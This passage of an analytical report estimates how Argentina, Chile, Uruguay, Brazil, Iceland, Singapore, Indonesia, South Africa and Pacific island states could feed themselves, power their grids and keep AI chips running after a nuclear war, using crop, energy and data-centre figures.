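Argentina is the most important of the three countries and the least stable. It has defaulted on its government debt nine times, and prices more than tripled in 2023. Under the food plan, the state would ration food, shut down most meat production and buy harvests in advance. Farmers might resist, as they did in 2008, when they blocked roads for months over export taxes and caused food shortages in the cities. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues add that the provinces have their own constitutions and rules, which would make a national response harder to organise.

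Politics is already slowing the data centres. Miller found that some investors were waiting for the 2027 presidential election to see whether President Javier Milei's tax breaks would last. Uruguay is much more stable, and Chile usually is, so it would make sense to keep spare chips and copies of models in all three countries. Argentines do have experience coping when money and institutions fail. During the crisis of 2001–02, provinces issued their own currencies and millions of people joined barter clubs. That experience might help them adapt, but it is weak evidence that they could run a large computing project.

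The three countries could also trade food for chips. A 50,000-tonne shipload of grain would feed more than 200,000 people for a year. A thousand servers holding 8,000 H100s weigh only about 130 tonnes and would nearly quadruple the three countries' guessed stock. A hungry northern city with idle data centres might accept such a trade, unless its government regarded the chips as strategic or took the food by force. Nobody seems to have studied this, but it may be the most realistic way for these countries to get more AI computing after a war.

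### Running, adapting and training

Argentina, Chile and Uruguay could run stored open-weight models for years, serving about as many users as New Zealand could. Argentina's fuel and engineers would make it easier to keep the servers running, but the chips would probably wear out before the power supply failed.

They could also adapt models, as the Latam-GPT team has already done. Running at a fifth of its peak speed, Clementina XXI could repeat the team's main training run in about a month, if engineers got the software working on its Intel chips and the weather service could spare the machine. Smaller adaptations would take hours or days. Access to hardware is less certain than the skills, because private companies own most of the chips.

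Training a competitive model is out of reach for now. Florez's slides include an estimate that 256 H200s, at 35% utilisation, would need about three and a half months to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The result would almost certainly be worse than Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and is already out of date. All 3,000 chips could do far more, but gathering them would be even harder than in New Zealand because their owners are spread over three countries.

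These countries are therefore unlikely to lead in AI soon after a war, unless a large data centre opens in Patagonia before it. They would have a better chance several years later if they kept their farms, refineries and power stations working and could trade food for chips that other countries no longer had the electricity to use.

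## Brazil

Brazil has about 213 million people, roughly three times as many as Argentina, Chile and Uruguay combined. It probably also has the widest range of industry in the Southern Hemisphere, making aircraft, trucks, steel and hydroelectric turbines. It produces more oil than it uses. But its main crops need warmth and most of its electricity depends on rain, so a nuclear winter could hurt Brazil more than Australia.

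### Crops that need warmth

Soybeans, maize and sugar cane dominate Brazilian farming, and all three stop growing at temperatures that wheat tolerates. Agronomists estimate how long a crop takes to ripen from its base temperature, below which it makes no progress:

days to ripen = heat needed in degree-days ÷ (average temperature − base temperature)

As a rough illustration, suppose maize needs 1,500 degree-days above 10°C and wheat needs 2,000 above 0°C. Cooling of 10°C then triples the maize season, from 100 days at 25°C to 300 days at 15°C, but only doubles the wheat season, from 100 days at 20°C to 200 days at 10°C. Cold nights can also stop maize and soybeans from setting seed, and frost kills both, but young wheat usually survives frost.

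Delayed ripening would be especially harmful in Brazil because many farmers grow two crops a year on the same land. They plant soybeans around October, harvest them early in the new year and immediately sow maize. This second crop provides about three quarters of the country's maize. In central Brazil the rains end around May. If the soybeans ripened six weeks late, the maize would run into the dry season, and many farmers would have to give up the second crop.

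Brazil's latitude gives it some protection, since tropical regions would cool less than the middle latitudes, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* notes. In a small war, losses might differ little between crops. Six crop models run with 5 Tg of soot gave average world losses of 17% for soybeans, 13% for maize and 11% for wheat, but the estimates for wheat varied between models by more than the two-point difference between wheat and maize.

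*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) also simulated maize after larger wars, using a model that includes damage from ultraviolet light. In the simulations, world production fell by 7% after 5 Tg of soot and by 80% after 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. The ultraviolet damage peaked six to eight years after the war.

### Eating the animal feed

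Brazil's recent harvests of about 140 million tonnes of maize and 170 million tonnes of soybeans contain nearly eight times the energy its population needs, at 2,100 kilocalories per person a day. Most of this harvest now feeds animals, in Brazil or abroad. If production fell by 67%, as Xia and colleagues found for Brazil after 150 Tg of soot, the two crops would still contain about 2.5 times the energy people need.

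Xia and colleagues nevertheless found that a fifth of Brazilians would go without food in that case, even if half of the feed grain went to people. One likely reason is that they used data from 2010, when Brazil harvested less than half as much maize and soybeans as it does now. Brazil could therefore do better today than they estimated, though nobody seems to have rerun the model with newer harvests.

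The government would have to choose which animals to kill. Brazil's chickens and pigs eat grain, but most of its cattle graze, so slaughtering the chickens and pigs first would free the most food. Soybeans need heating before people can digest them properly, and Brazil's crushing plants already heat them when making animal feed.

Losing fertiliser imports could undo much of this advantage. Brazil imports about 85% of its fertiliser, and the soils of the Cerrado, the savanna where much of the soy and maize grows, are naturally acidic and short of phosphorus. Soybeans get most of their nitrogen from bacteria on their roots, but they still need phosphate and potash. The soil holds some of both from earlier years, so yields would probably decline over several seasons. By then the climate might also be near its coldest.

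### Oil from the seabed and fuel from sugar cane

Brazil produces well over 3 million barrels of oil a day and uses about 2.5 million. It has too few refineries to make all its own fuel, so it imports roughly a quarter of its diesel. If imports stopped, Brazil would face an unpleasant but manageable shortage, whereas New Zealand would lose all its fuel.

Most of Brazil's oil lies several kilometres beneath the seabed, under about two kilometres of water. Floating platforms extract it using turbines, valves and control systems that are partly imported. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, has more experience with such fields than almost any other company. It would not need to keep every platform running. If Brazil cut its oil use to a fifth, it would need 500,000 barrels a day, which three of the largest platforms could supply. Technicians could strip the others for parts.

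Brazil makes about 37 billion litres of ethanol a year, mostly from sugar cane and the rest from maize. Petrol sold in Brazil is 30% ethanol, and most cars can run on ethanol alone. Cane mills burn the crushed stalks to power themselves and sell spare electricity to the grid.

Ordinary diesel engines can't burn ethanol without modification, so it would not directly replace the fuel in tractors, trucks or most backup generators. Some power stations can be converted to burn it, as Petrobras did with a gas turbine at Juiz de Fora, north of Rio de Janeiro, in 2010. A suitable generator burns about half a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running a thousand H100-equivalents would take about 17,000 litres a day, less than 0.02% of Brazil's ethanol production.

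Sugarcane tolerates cold even less than maize does. If nuclear winter cut ethanol production by 80%, the loss Shi and colleagues found for maize worldwide, Brazil would still have more than 7 billion litres a year. The mills might have to give up some land to food crops, but the priority users would probably have enough ethanol.

### Electricity that depends on rain

Brazil had 219 GW of generating capacity in 2026, 77% of it renewable, according to S&P Global's *Brazil leads Latin America in data center growth on renewable energy* (2026). Hydropower usually supplies a little more than half of the country's electricity. Full reservoirs store energy equal to roughly four months of national electricity demand, compared with a little over one month in New Zealand.

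A long drought would empty Brazil's reservoirs. River flow falls by a larger percentage than rainfall because soil and plants take up water before it reaches the river. For example, a river basin that gets 1,500 millimetres of rain a year and loses 1,000 to evaporation and plants has 500 left for the river. If the rain halved and darker, cooler weather cut the losses by 40%, the river would get only 150 millimetres, 70% less than before. The summer monsoon fills Brazil's most important reservoirs, and nuclear-winter models predict large falls in monsoon rain.

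If hydropower fell by 70%, Brazil would lose nearly 40% of its electricity. A severe nuclear winter would also cut most of its solar power, which provides about a tenth of its electricity. Brazil would have more than 40 GW left on average. That is a thousand times what the country's AI chips probably use, so an unstable grid would be a greater danger to a data centre than a shortage of power. In August 2023, a fault in the north-eastern state of Ceará blacked out parts of nearly every state.

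Brazilians have coped with an electricity shortage before. During the 2001 drought, the government told most households and businesses to cut their use by a fifth or face penalties, and they managed it for about nine months. A nuclear winter would require deeper cuts for years.

Brazil is also better able to repair its grid than most southern states. Its factories make hydroelectric turbines, generators and large transformers, and a steelworks in Minas Gerais makes the electrical steel used in transformer cores. Transformer factories in Australia and Argentina have to import this steel. Brazilian factories still need foreign electronics and some insulating materials, but the ability to make transformer cores gives the country a much better chance of keeping a data centre powered ten years after a war.

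Two nuclear reactors at Angra, on the coast west of Rio de Janeiro, provide 2–3% of Brazil's electricity. They don't depend on the weather, but Brazil sends its uranium abroad to be converted into a gas before enrichment. Without trade, the reactors would run only until they used up the fuel already in the country.

### Little of the planned computing exists

Brazil has about half of Latin America's data-centre capacity. Developers have asked to connect much more, but the table shows that they have built little of it.

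| Stage | Power | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect data centres to the grid | More than 56 GW | September |
| Data centres selected in the year's first grid-access round | 7 GW | Reported in November |
| Under construction | 660 MW | August |
| Operating | 706 MW | August |

Machado da Costa (2026) reports the 56 GW figure in *Redata encontra fila de mais de 56 GW por energia* and says the state energy planning agency is trying to separate real projects from those that may never happen. Filling 56 GW with AI chips at 1.1 kW each would take about 51 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2026. The 7 GW figure, from Nexithon Technologies' *Brazil's 38 GW AI Data Center Queue Is Not a Build-Out* (2026), covers 38 data centres that the grid operator has chosen but whose owners may not have started building.

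The two lower figures come from the property company JLL. In JLL's summary, *Brazil Data Center Report shows record growth in 2026*, Picerni (2026) expected another 134 MW to open in the second half of the year, which would bring the total to about 840 MW. *Com avanço da IA, capacidade energética para data centers no Brasil* (Ministério das Comunicações, 2026) gives a higher figure of 1 GW, but this is the power that data centres have contracted to buy, including power for cooling.

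Most of the growth is around São Paulo and Campinas, which together have 83% of the operating capacity. Planned capacity there has risen to more than 2 GW (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Projetos de data centers em São Paulo saltam de 375 MW*). A data centre takes up to 18 months to build, but a transmission line takes up to seven years (Sestrem, 2026, *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina*). Many of these projects would therefore be without power if a war began before the early 2030s.

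Nobody seems to publish the number of AI chips in Brazil. If the operating sites draw 60% of their capacity on average, and AI accounts for a tenth of that, as assumed for Australia, AI chips use about 42 MW, equivalent to 30,000 H100s. If Brazil instead has half of the 100,000 assumed earlier for Latin America, the number is 50,000. But a JLL manager told S&P Global that about 60% of Brazil's data processing happens abroad, and the share for AI may be higher, which suggests fewer chips in Brazil. Thirty thousand is a reasonable working guess, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

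### TikTok's data centre in Ceará

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the main customer for a data centre under construction near the port of Pecém, in Ceará. Building began in January 2026 and the first phase should open in 2027, according to *A grande caixa preta da campanha eleitoral do Ceará* (Linhares, 2026). The data centre would use 200 to 300 MW, with plans to expand to 1 GW, which is about two thirds of what the whole state uses now.

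At 1.1 kW each, 300 MW could power about 270,000 H100-equivalents, nine times the guess for all of Brazil. The real number will probably be far lower. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg article reporting that ByteDance says the site is not for training AI and will support TikTok in markets outside Brazil, China, Europe and the United States. Serving videos takes mostly storage and ordinary processors. But TikTok also uses AI to choose which videos to show, and if AI chips used even a tenth of the power, Brazil's stock of them would almost double.

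American export policy could limit the number of AI chips in Brazil. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that companies would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil and four Asian countries, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Banks had hoped to complete a $1.2 billion loan for the Pecém site that month, but put it off after the announcement. ByteDance might avoid the rule by using cheaper chips, which are exempt. Any chips still waiting for a licence when a war started would never arrive.

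Local opposition is another obstacle. In September, federal prosecutors and public defenders sued to stop the site from operating until its builders consult the Anacé, an indigenous people, and complete a full environmental study (Monteiro, 2026, *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*). Construction has continued. A second project nearby, supposedly worth R$350 billion, is even less certain because *Além do TikTok* (Diário do Nordeste, 2026) relied on an anonymous source, who said in July that an announcement was coming soon.

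### Tax breaks, a national plan and Petrobras's supercomputers

Import taxes have long made servers expensive in Brazil. In September 2026 the government enacted Redata, a scheme that suspends federal taxes on electronic components and computing equipment for data centres (Cordeiro, 2026, *Corrida global por data centers abre oportunidade única ao Brasil*). An earlier version had lapsed in February because the Senate didn't vote on it in time. DC Byte's *Brazil* says that version's conditions included using renewable energy, investing in research and keeping some capacity for Brazilian customers. The last condition would matter most after a war if it meant that local engineers already knew how to use the machines.

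In 2024 the government announced a national AI plan, promising R$23 billion by 2028 and one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The supercomputer does not seem to be running yet. The communications ministry is also spending R$46.3 million on a platform to link small data centres away from the big cities. The network would be of little use for training a large model, but it would be a sensible way to keep smaller models running if São Paulo lost power.

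Petrobras has large computers that it uses to search for oil. Its Pégaso machine has about 2,000 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to some 600 H100s, and the company has since bought a larger machine called Harpia. At 35% utilisation, Pégaso could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, 13 times the computing used to adapt Latam-GPT. Pégaso would need about seven months to match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. The national scientific computing laboratory in Petrópolis has a few hundred more chips of the H100's generation in its Santos Dumont supercomputer.

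Petrobras may be the organisation in South America best prepared to run AI models after a nuclear war. It owns the chips, produces its own fuel and employs thousands of engineers. The government controls the company, so ministers could redirect its computers without seizing anything from a foreign company or unlocking anyone else's servers.

### Ceitec is about 13 generations behind

Brazil is one of the few southern countries with a chip factory. Ceitec, a state-owned company in Porto Alegre, became known for identification tags for cattle, vehicles and goods. Its factory was built around a 600-nanometre process licensed from the German company X-Fab. The H100 uses a process in the 5-nanometre class, about 13 generations later. (These names once described the size of a chip's smallest features and are now mostly labels.)

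Intel used a process similar to Ceitec's for some of its Pentium processors in 1994. Each had about 3.3 million transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion, as many as some 24,000 of those Pentiums. Even if Ceitec could make that many chips, they would be too slow and use too much power to replace one H100, and Brazil couldn't buy the tools to make better ones after a war.

Ceitec could still help keep existing AI chips working. A previous government began closing the company, but the current one reversed this in 2023 and wants it to make power-control chips from silicon carbide. Similar parts go into power supplies, solar equipment and motor drives, which can fail long before the processors they serve. Ceitec imports most of its wafers, gases and chemicals, so it would need stocks of them. Other Brazilian companies package memory chips from imported silicon, and their technicians could repair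 circuit boards.

### Researchers and models

A plausible guess is that Brazil has a few thousand AI researchers, including doctoral students, though there is no agreed count. The universities of São Paulo, Campinas and Goiás have large groups. Far fewer researchers have trained large language models, though probably more than in any other South American country.

Like the team behind Latam-GPT, Brazilian developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Maritaca AI, which has roots at the University of Campinas, made the first Sabiá models in 2023. The largest was a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its extra training used at most 3% of the computing that went into the original, or about 1.6 × 10²² operations, an eighth of Latam-GPT's total. Maritaca has released newer models without publishing their size. The University of Goiás and its partners adapted Google's 4-billion-parameter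 Gemma 3 model by training it on about 13 billion tokens. One eight-chip H100 server could repeat that training in little more than a day.

The best-documented models that Brazilians have trained from scratch are very small. TeenyTinyLlama has at most 460 million parameters. Its successor, Tucano, has up to 2.4 billion, but its developers trained it on a German university's computers. Brazilian engineers could therefore adapt a stored model with confidence, but almost none of them have trained a large one from scratch.

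### Would the country hold together?

Refuge studies give a lot of weight to social cohesion and political stability, and Brazil looks weak on both. It is one of the world's most unequal large countries, and about 40,000 people a year die by violence there. In their count of people without food, Xia and colleagues assume each country would distribute its supplies to feed as many people as possible. If richer Brazilians bought more than their share, poor people could starve even after a harvest large enough to feed everyone.

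In May 2018, truck drivers angry about diesel prices blocked Brazil's roads for about ten days, causing the kind of disruption that could follow a nuclear war. Filling stations and some airports ran out of fuel, and tens of millions of chickens died because feed couldn't reach the farms. The army had to escort fuel tankers. Brazil had plenty of food and fuel at the time and lacked only the means to move them. Criminal gangs could make rationing even harder. In 2025 investigators accused the largest gang, the PCC, of laundering money through about a thousand filling stations and buying into ethanol mills.

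The government is better at reaching poor people than these problems suggest. It pays a monthly benefit to around 50 million people through a national register, and in 2020 it used the register and a new phone app to send emergency pandemic payments to about 68 million. The same records could direct food to the families who needed it most. Using them requires working data centres and phones, which gives the government a reason to protect its computing.

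Brazil's size also means that order might break down in some parts of the country and not in others. The state of São Paulo has about as many people as Argentina, and it contains most of Brazil's data centres, several of its best universities and about half of its sugar cane. If order broke down elsewhere, São Paulo might still be able to maintain an AI programme, using oil from the fields off its coast. But it would also attract huge numbers of hungry people. This possibility is speculative, but it could matter more than Brazil's average stability, which is all that a national score measures.

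### What Brazil could do with its chips

Brazil's H100-equivalents, guessed at 30,000, could run stored open-weight models for hundreds of thousands of people at once. If 20% of those still working failed each year, about 10,000 would be left after five years, still several times what New Zealand has today. Petrobras's machines would be the safest to start with because they don't depend on a foreign cloud company.

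Brazil could also easily adapt a model, and it has more people who have done this than its neighbours do. An adapted model would be most valuable in farming, where it could help growers choose faster-ripening maize or move wheat into areas that were too hot for it before the war. Embrapa, the state agricultural research company, spent decades adapting soybeans to the tropics and could supply the records for such a model.

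Brazil could in theory train a large model, since its stock of chips is guessed to be three times the 10,000 in the Australian example. But the government would have to take the chips from many owners during a food emergency, and a stored model would probably still be better than the new one.

Brazil's chances of a relative lead would probably improve with time. In the first few years, drought, failed harvests and disorder could leave the government unable to attend to AI. If Brazil got through those years, its oil, ethanol and factories for electrical transformers could keep a shrinking stock of chips running after countries that depended on imported parts began to lose theirs.

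## Iceland, Singapore, Indonesia, South Africa and the small Pacific islands

Australia and Brazil grow a lot of food, produce fuel and have tens of thousands of AI chips. Each country in the table lacks at least one of these. The chip numbers are guesses, and most could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Country | Food after 150 Tg of soot | Electricity | H100-equivalents today |
|---|---|---|---|
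| Iceland | Enough | Hydro and geothermal | 25,000 |
| Singapore | Imports more than 90% in normal times | Imported gas | 60,000 |
| Indonesia | Too little | Its own coal, gas and geothermal heat | 5,000 |
| South Africa | Far too little | Its own coal, with a weak grid | 6,000 |
| Solomon Islands and Vanuatu | Enough | Mostly imported diesel | Almost none |

### Iceland

Iceland's data centres use about 70 MW, or 3.5% of the country's electricity, according to Landsvirkjun (2026), the state power company. Many started out mining cryptocurrency. Nordic Labour Journal's *Iceland ditches crypto mining for AI* reports that one large operator, atNorth, stopped making or renewing mining deals in 2022 as AI customers arrived. But atNorth's chief executive said that data centres only three years old couldn't host AI hardware, which needs more power and cooling. Some of the 70 MW is therefore probably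 still used for other work.

Nobody seems to publish the share of Iceland's data-centre power used for AI. atNorth has agreed to provide 57 MW to Crusoe, an American AI cloud company. *Verne and Nscale announce 15MW AI infrastructure deployment* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that another operator, Verne, is leasing 15 MW to the British company Nscale for about 4,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Half of the Verne capacity was in place by April (BeBeez, 2026). The two contracts total 72 MW, more than the 70 MW that all of Iceland's data centres were using in June, so some of the contracted capacity can't have been running yet. If AI used half of the 70 MW, Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents, half the working figure for Australia.

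Iceland would have plenty of electricity. Its aluminium smelters used about 12,500 GWh in 2022, or 65% of the country's total, according to The Irish Times' *You need to offset some of your capacity* (2023). Without imported alumina they would close, freeing about 20 times as much power as Iceland's data centres use. Most of the electricity comes from dams, which are sensitive to the weather. Landsvirkjun, the national power company, had a difficult start to 2025 after a long drought, and a nuclear winter would freeze rivers and slow the melting of glaciers. But geothermal stations produce roughly 30% of Iceland's electricity, so the country would still have about 600 MW even if every dam stopped. Geothermal water also heats most homes.

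Fuel is scarcer. Iceland imports all its diesel, petrol, kerosene and jet fuel, which made up a quarter of the energy it used in 2024 (Statistics Iceland, 2026). Iceland passed Boyd and Wilson's food test, but much of its surplus is probably fish, and fishing boats run on diesel. Jehn and colleagues count heavy reliance on fishing as a weakness in a nuclear winter because catches would fall in most seas. They also cite a finding that deep frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N, and Iceland is at about 65°N.

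Iceland's worst problem may be where its chips are. The country has no army but belongs to NATO, and allied aircraft use the Keflavík air base to hunt Russian submarines. Verne's campus and atNorth's site for Crusoe are within a few kilometres of the runway. Víkurfréttir's *Stærsta gervigreindarský Norðurlanda stækkar á Fitjum* (2026) describes the atNorth site as one of the largest AI clouds in the Nordic countries. One nuclear weapon aimed at the base could destroy most of Iceland's AI computing. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion 400 kilometres above London would also reach Reykjavík.

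Sites in the north would be safer. The data centre company Borealis is adding 12 MW to its campus at Blönduós, on the north coast, and equipping it for liquid-cooled Nvidia hardware. A data centre costing more than 120 billion krónur could follow at Bakki, also in the north, but Iceland Review's *ISK 120 Billion Data Centre Planned for Bakki Near Húsavík* (2026) says officials were still reviewing the zoning in September.

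Iceland has some relevant skills. For instance, the Reykjavík company Miðeind worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. But the country's population is so small that it might have only a handful of engineers who could restart a foreign company's cluster without help.

### Singapore

Singapore has more than 70 data centres with about 1.4 GW of capacity, according to eWeek's *Singapore's AI Infrastructure Push*. The Real Deal's *Singapore plots data center expansion on Jurong Island* (2025) puts capacity at about 1 GW in January 2025. The Star's *Singapore allocates 200MW of new data centre capacity to four operators* (2026) reports that the government allocated another 200 MW in August 2026. The four operators have yet to build this capacity.

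If the 1.4 GW runs at 60% of capacity and AI uses a tenth of that, as assumed for Brazil, AI chips draw 84 MW, equivalent to 60,000 H100s. The lower count would give about 43,000. Estimates based on Nvidia's sales figures can be much higher because many customers pay through Singapore offices. Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue there in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2% of its products there by value.

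Singapore imports almost all its energy. Imported gas generates 95% of its electricity, according to the Energy Market Authority's *Higher Electricity & Town Gas Tariffs for July-September 2026* (2026). In 2025, 40% of the gas came through pipelines from Malaysia and Indonesia and the rest came by ship, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore buys more LNG from outside of Middle East*.

Singapore could still power its AI chips for a while without gas. Its power stations can also burn diesel, and their owners must keep a reserve of it (Ong and Stapczynski, 2026, *Singapore Is Procuring More LNG as Iran War Cuts Some Supply*). The chips alone would need about 540,000 litres of diesel a day. A million barrels, a small fraction of what the island's oil terminals can hold, would power them for more than nine months.

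Food would run out sooner. Singapore imports more than 90% of its food, according to the Singapore Food Agency's *Singapore Food Statistics 2024*. In 2025, local farms supplied 8% of the fibre people ate and 25% of the protein, according to the 2025 edition. The targets for 2035 are 20% and 30%. Even meeting them would do little in a famine, because the farms mainly produce vegetables, eggs and fish, while most calories come from imported rice, wheat and cooking oil.

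Unlike any Southern Hemisphere state, Singapore has large, modern chip factories. Micron makes about 98% of its flash memory there, according to the government's Economic Development Board in *Chip players in Singapore ride AI wave to bump up investments* (2026). Flash memory can store a model's weights but can't run the model. GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company UMC make processors and control chips in Singapore using older methods. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* lists typical uses for such companies' chips, including cars, industrial controllers and the power supplies of AI servers.

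UMC's newest Singapore factory uses a 22-nanometre process, about four generations older than the one used for the H100. The head of Singapore's semiconductor association says in EDB's *Is Singapore losing out on the AI chip boom* that none of the country's factories has extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. China's SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without it, but companies need years of experience with that process to do so.

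An older process can still produce a weak AI chip. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was made at 28 nanometres and could run models but not train them. It had about a twentieth of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and about a hundredth of its memory bandwidth, which matters more for large language models. Singapore's fabs might make something similar after a war if they had a finished design and enough stored wafers, gases and spare parts. They would probably run out of supplies before making enough chips to matter.

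Micron is also building a plant in Singapore to package the fast memory that AI chips use. EDB's *What makes Singapore a prime location for semiconductor companies driving innovation* gives the plant's starting date as 2026. The plant would stack and connect memory chips, but Micron makes those chips elsewhere, and Singapore would still have no processors to attach them to.

The fabs would be more useful for repairs. Their technicians can find a fault inside a chip, and the factories could make some of the simpler parts that fail in power supplies and cooling systems. Singapore also has strong universities and some experience training language models. The national programme AI Singapore released SEA-LION in 2023. Its engineers trained the 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on about a trillion tokens, using roughly a third of the computing used to adapt Latam-GPT. Later versions started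 from foreign open-weight models.

### Indonesia and Batam

Unlike Singapore, Indonesia has surplus energy in normal times. It produces 184% of the energy it uses, according to Boyd and Wilson's figures, and exports more coal for power stations than any other country. Its diesel has contained 40% palm-oil fuel since 2025, though oil palms would suffer in the cold of a nuclear winter.

Indonesia could also feed its people after a medium-sized soot injection. After a 150 Tg injection, its food production would be about 16% below Boyd and Wilson's threshold. Their study looked only at the national level, so they note that some islands might do better than the average. Jehn and colleagues add that political or social unrest could put the country at risk.

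Indonesia could supply Singapore with gas. Enerdata lists two pipelines between them, a 654-kilometre line from the West Natuna gas fields and a 468-kilometre line from Sumatra through the island of Batam. But these flows are shrinking, which is partly why S&P Global, in an August report, expects Singapore to need more shipped gas from 2027.

Indonesia might also keep the gas. In January 2022 it stopped exporting coal for several weeks because its own power stations were short of it, and that April it banned most palm oil exports to hold down prices at home. Shortages after a nuclear war would be far worse. Food exports to Singapore would be plausible after 27 Tg of soot but not after 150 Tg.

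Batam is about 20 kilometres from Singapore, and developers have promoted it as a place for data centres that Singapore has no room for. Several companies, including a venture between Indonesia's Telkom and Singapore's Singtel, have announced campuses of tens of megawatts each. There seems to be no reliable public count of the AI chips running there. Far more of Singapore's overflow has gone to Johor, in Malaysia.

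Batam's location is still useful because a data centre there could draw on the Sumatran gas before it reached Singapore, and engineers could cross from Singapore by boat. Indonesia would control the site and the fuel, so Singapore would have to offer skills, repairs or software in return. The two countries already cooperate in AI, and Indonesian developers built some of their Sahabat-AI models on Singapore's SEA-LION. The table's figure of 5,000 H100-equivalents for Indonesia assumes that it has a tenth of Australia's stock, which is little more than a guess.

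### South Africa

South Africa's best asset may be Sasol's plant at Secunda, east of Johannesburg, which turns coal into petrol, diesel and chemicals. Australia and New Zealand have nothing comparable. The plant can produce about 150,000 barrels a day, more than a quarter of the country's normal fuel use. With strict rationing, that would be enough for essential farming, transport and repairs, as long as Sasol could maintain the plant.

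Coal also generates around 80% of South Africa's electricity, but the grid is weak. Old power stations broke down so often that the state power company, Eskom, imposed rolling cuts on more than 300 days in 2023. Cuts have been much rarer since 2024. During the outages, many businesses bought batteries and generators, and Eskom's engineers learned to cut demand to keep the whole grid from collapsing. This equipment and experience would be useful after a war, though the power stations would still need parts.

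The Koeberg nuclear plant near Cape Town has two reactors with a combined capacity of about 1.9 GW and supplies around 5% of South Africa's electricity. Eskom has refitted both reactors to run into the 2040s. But it imports their fuel and replaces part of it about every 18 months, so without trade the reactors would probably stop within two or three years.

AI computing is scarce in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade*. In 2025 the telecoms and data centre company Cassava announced an "AI factory" in South Africa that would start with 3,000 Nvidia GPUs. There seems to be no independent count of how many are working. If all 3,000 are, and cloud companies and universities have about as many again, South Africa has about 6,000 H100-equivalents, twice the guess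 for New Zealand.

Food shortages would prevent South Africa from leading AI development after a very large war. Jehn and colleagues list southern Africa among the places that earlier research describes as more resilient to nuclear winter, but Xia and colleagues' bleak result deserves more weight because it comes from a crop simulation specifically for South Africa. After a medium-sized soot injection, the food shortfall would be much smaller, and a government that could import some grain might keep Secunda, the grid and a small computing cluster running.

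### Solomon Islands and Vanuatu

Most people in the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu live in villages and grow much of their own food, including taro, yams and cassava. This takes little diesel or fertiliser, which helps explain why the islands could stay fed without trade. But an economy like this has little use for large power stations or data centres. The main towns get most of their electricity from diesel generators, and both countries depend on very few undersea cables.

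A school in Honiara or Port Vila could run a small AI model already saved on a solar-powered laptop, at least once the sky had cleared. That might be valuable to a doctor or mechanic, but it is about the most Solomon Islands or Vanuatu could do with AI, even if every islander survived.

### Which states could fill each other's gaps by sea?

Australia and Singapore are the best match because Australia has the food and gas that Singapore lacks, and Singapore can refine more than a million barrels of oil a day. Australia produces roughly 300,000 barrels of crude and similar liquids a day and sends most of it to Asia. That output would be about enough for Australia if it cut its fuel use by four-fifths. It could ship the oil to Singapore and get it back as diesel.

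The shipping Singapore would need looks manageable. Feeding its 6 million people 2,100 kilocalories a day would take about 28 shiploads of grain a year, each of 50,000 tonnes. Powering the AI chips would take one or two cargoes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year, and running the city at a fifth of its normal electricity use would take about 20. The voyage from Western Australia takes about a week.

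The Iran war provided a partial test. *Singapore deals with Hormuz crisis via Aussie LNG, grid management* (Cuello Franco, 2026) reports that Australian gas replaced blockaded supplies from Qatar, and that as of May, homes and businesses had not cut their power use. But Qatari gas had met less than 10% of Singapore's electricity needs, and shipping, insurance and payments still worked. Australia is also one of Singapore's main food suppliers.

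A harsher bargain would be to move the chips to Australia. Servers holding 60,000 H100s would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, so one small ship could carry them, and they would more than double Australia's stock of chips. An Australian government might prefer this to sending grain every two weeks for years, and it would gain most if the engineers came too. Singapore would have good reason to refuse unless its people could also go, or Australia promised to keep feeding them.

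Iceland's nearest trading partners would be starving or bombed, but it would need little fuel. A fifth of its normal diesel and petrol use would fill about two ordinary tankers a year. Argentina or Brazil could spare that much, though the voyage is more than 10,000 kilometres. Iceland could trade AI chips for the fuel. Its 25,000 H100-equivalents, if they survived, would be eight times the guessed combined stock of Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

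South Africa is harder to help because it has so many people. Feeding the 41 million who would lack food after 150 Tg of soot would take a shipload of grain every two days. By the cautious estimate, Argentina's surplus would feed only about half of them, and Chile would want some of it. South Africa could offer coal in exchange, but Argentina would have little need for it because it has its own gas.

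Indonesia could decide whether trade between Australia and Singapore works, because the short sea routes pass through its straits. Its government would be unlikely to let grain ships sail past hungry ports. On Boyd and Wilson's figures, Indonesia would be unable to feed 44 million of its people, and Australia could feed them as well as Singapore. On Xia and colleagues' figures, about 123 million Indonesians would need food, more than Australia could feed.

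## How the cases compare with one another and with the damaged great powers

No state in the table is strong in every column. The chip numbers are rough guesses for late 2026, and most could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| State | Food after 150 Tg of soot | Electricity | Liquid fuel | H100-equivalents | AI specialists | Exposure to attack | Highest plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
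| Australia | Surplus | Ample coal and gas | Imports most refined fuel | 50,000 | Many, but few with frontier experience | Bases linked to the US | Training, though rarely worthwhile |
| New Zealand | Enough if farmers keep their herds | Hydro and geothermal | Imports all refined fuel | 3,000 | A few hundred | Low | Adapting |
| Argentina, Chile and Uruguay | Argentina's surplus could cover Chile | Gas and hydro | Argentina refines its own oil | 3,000 | A small group with adaptation experience | Low | Adapting |
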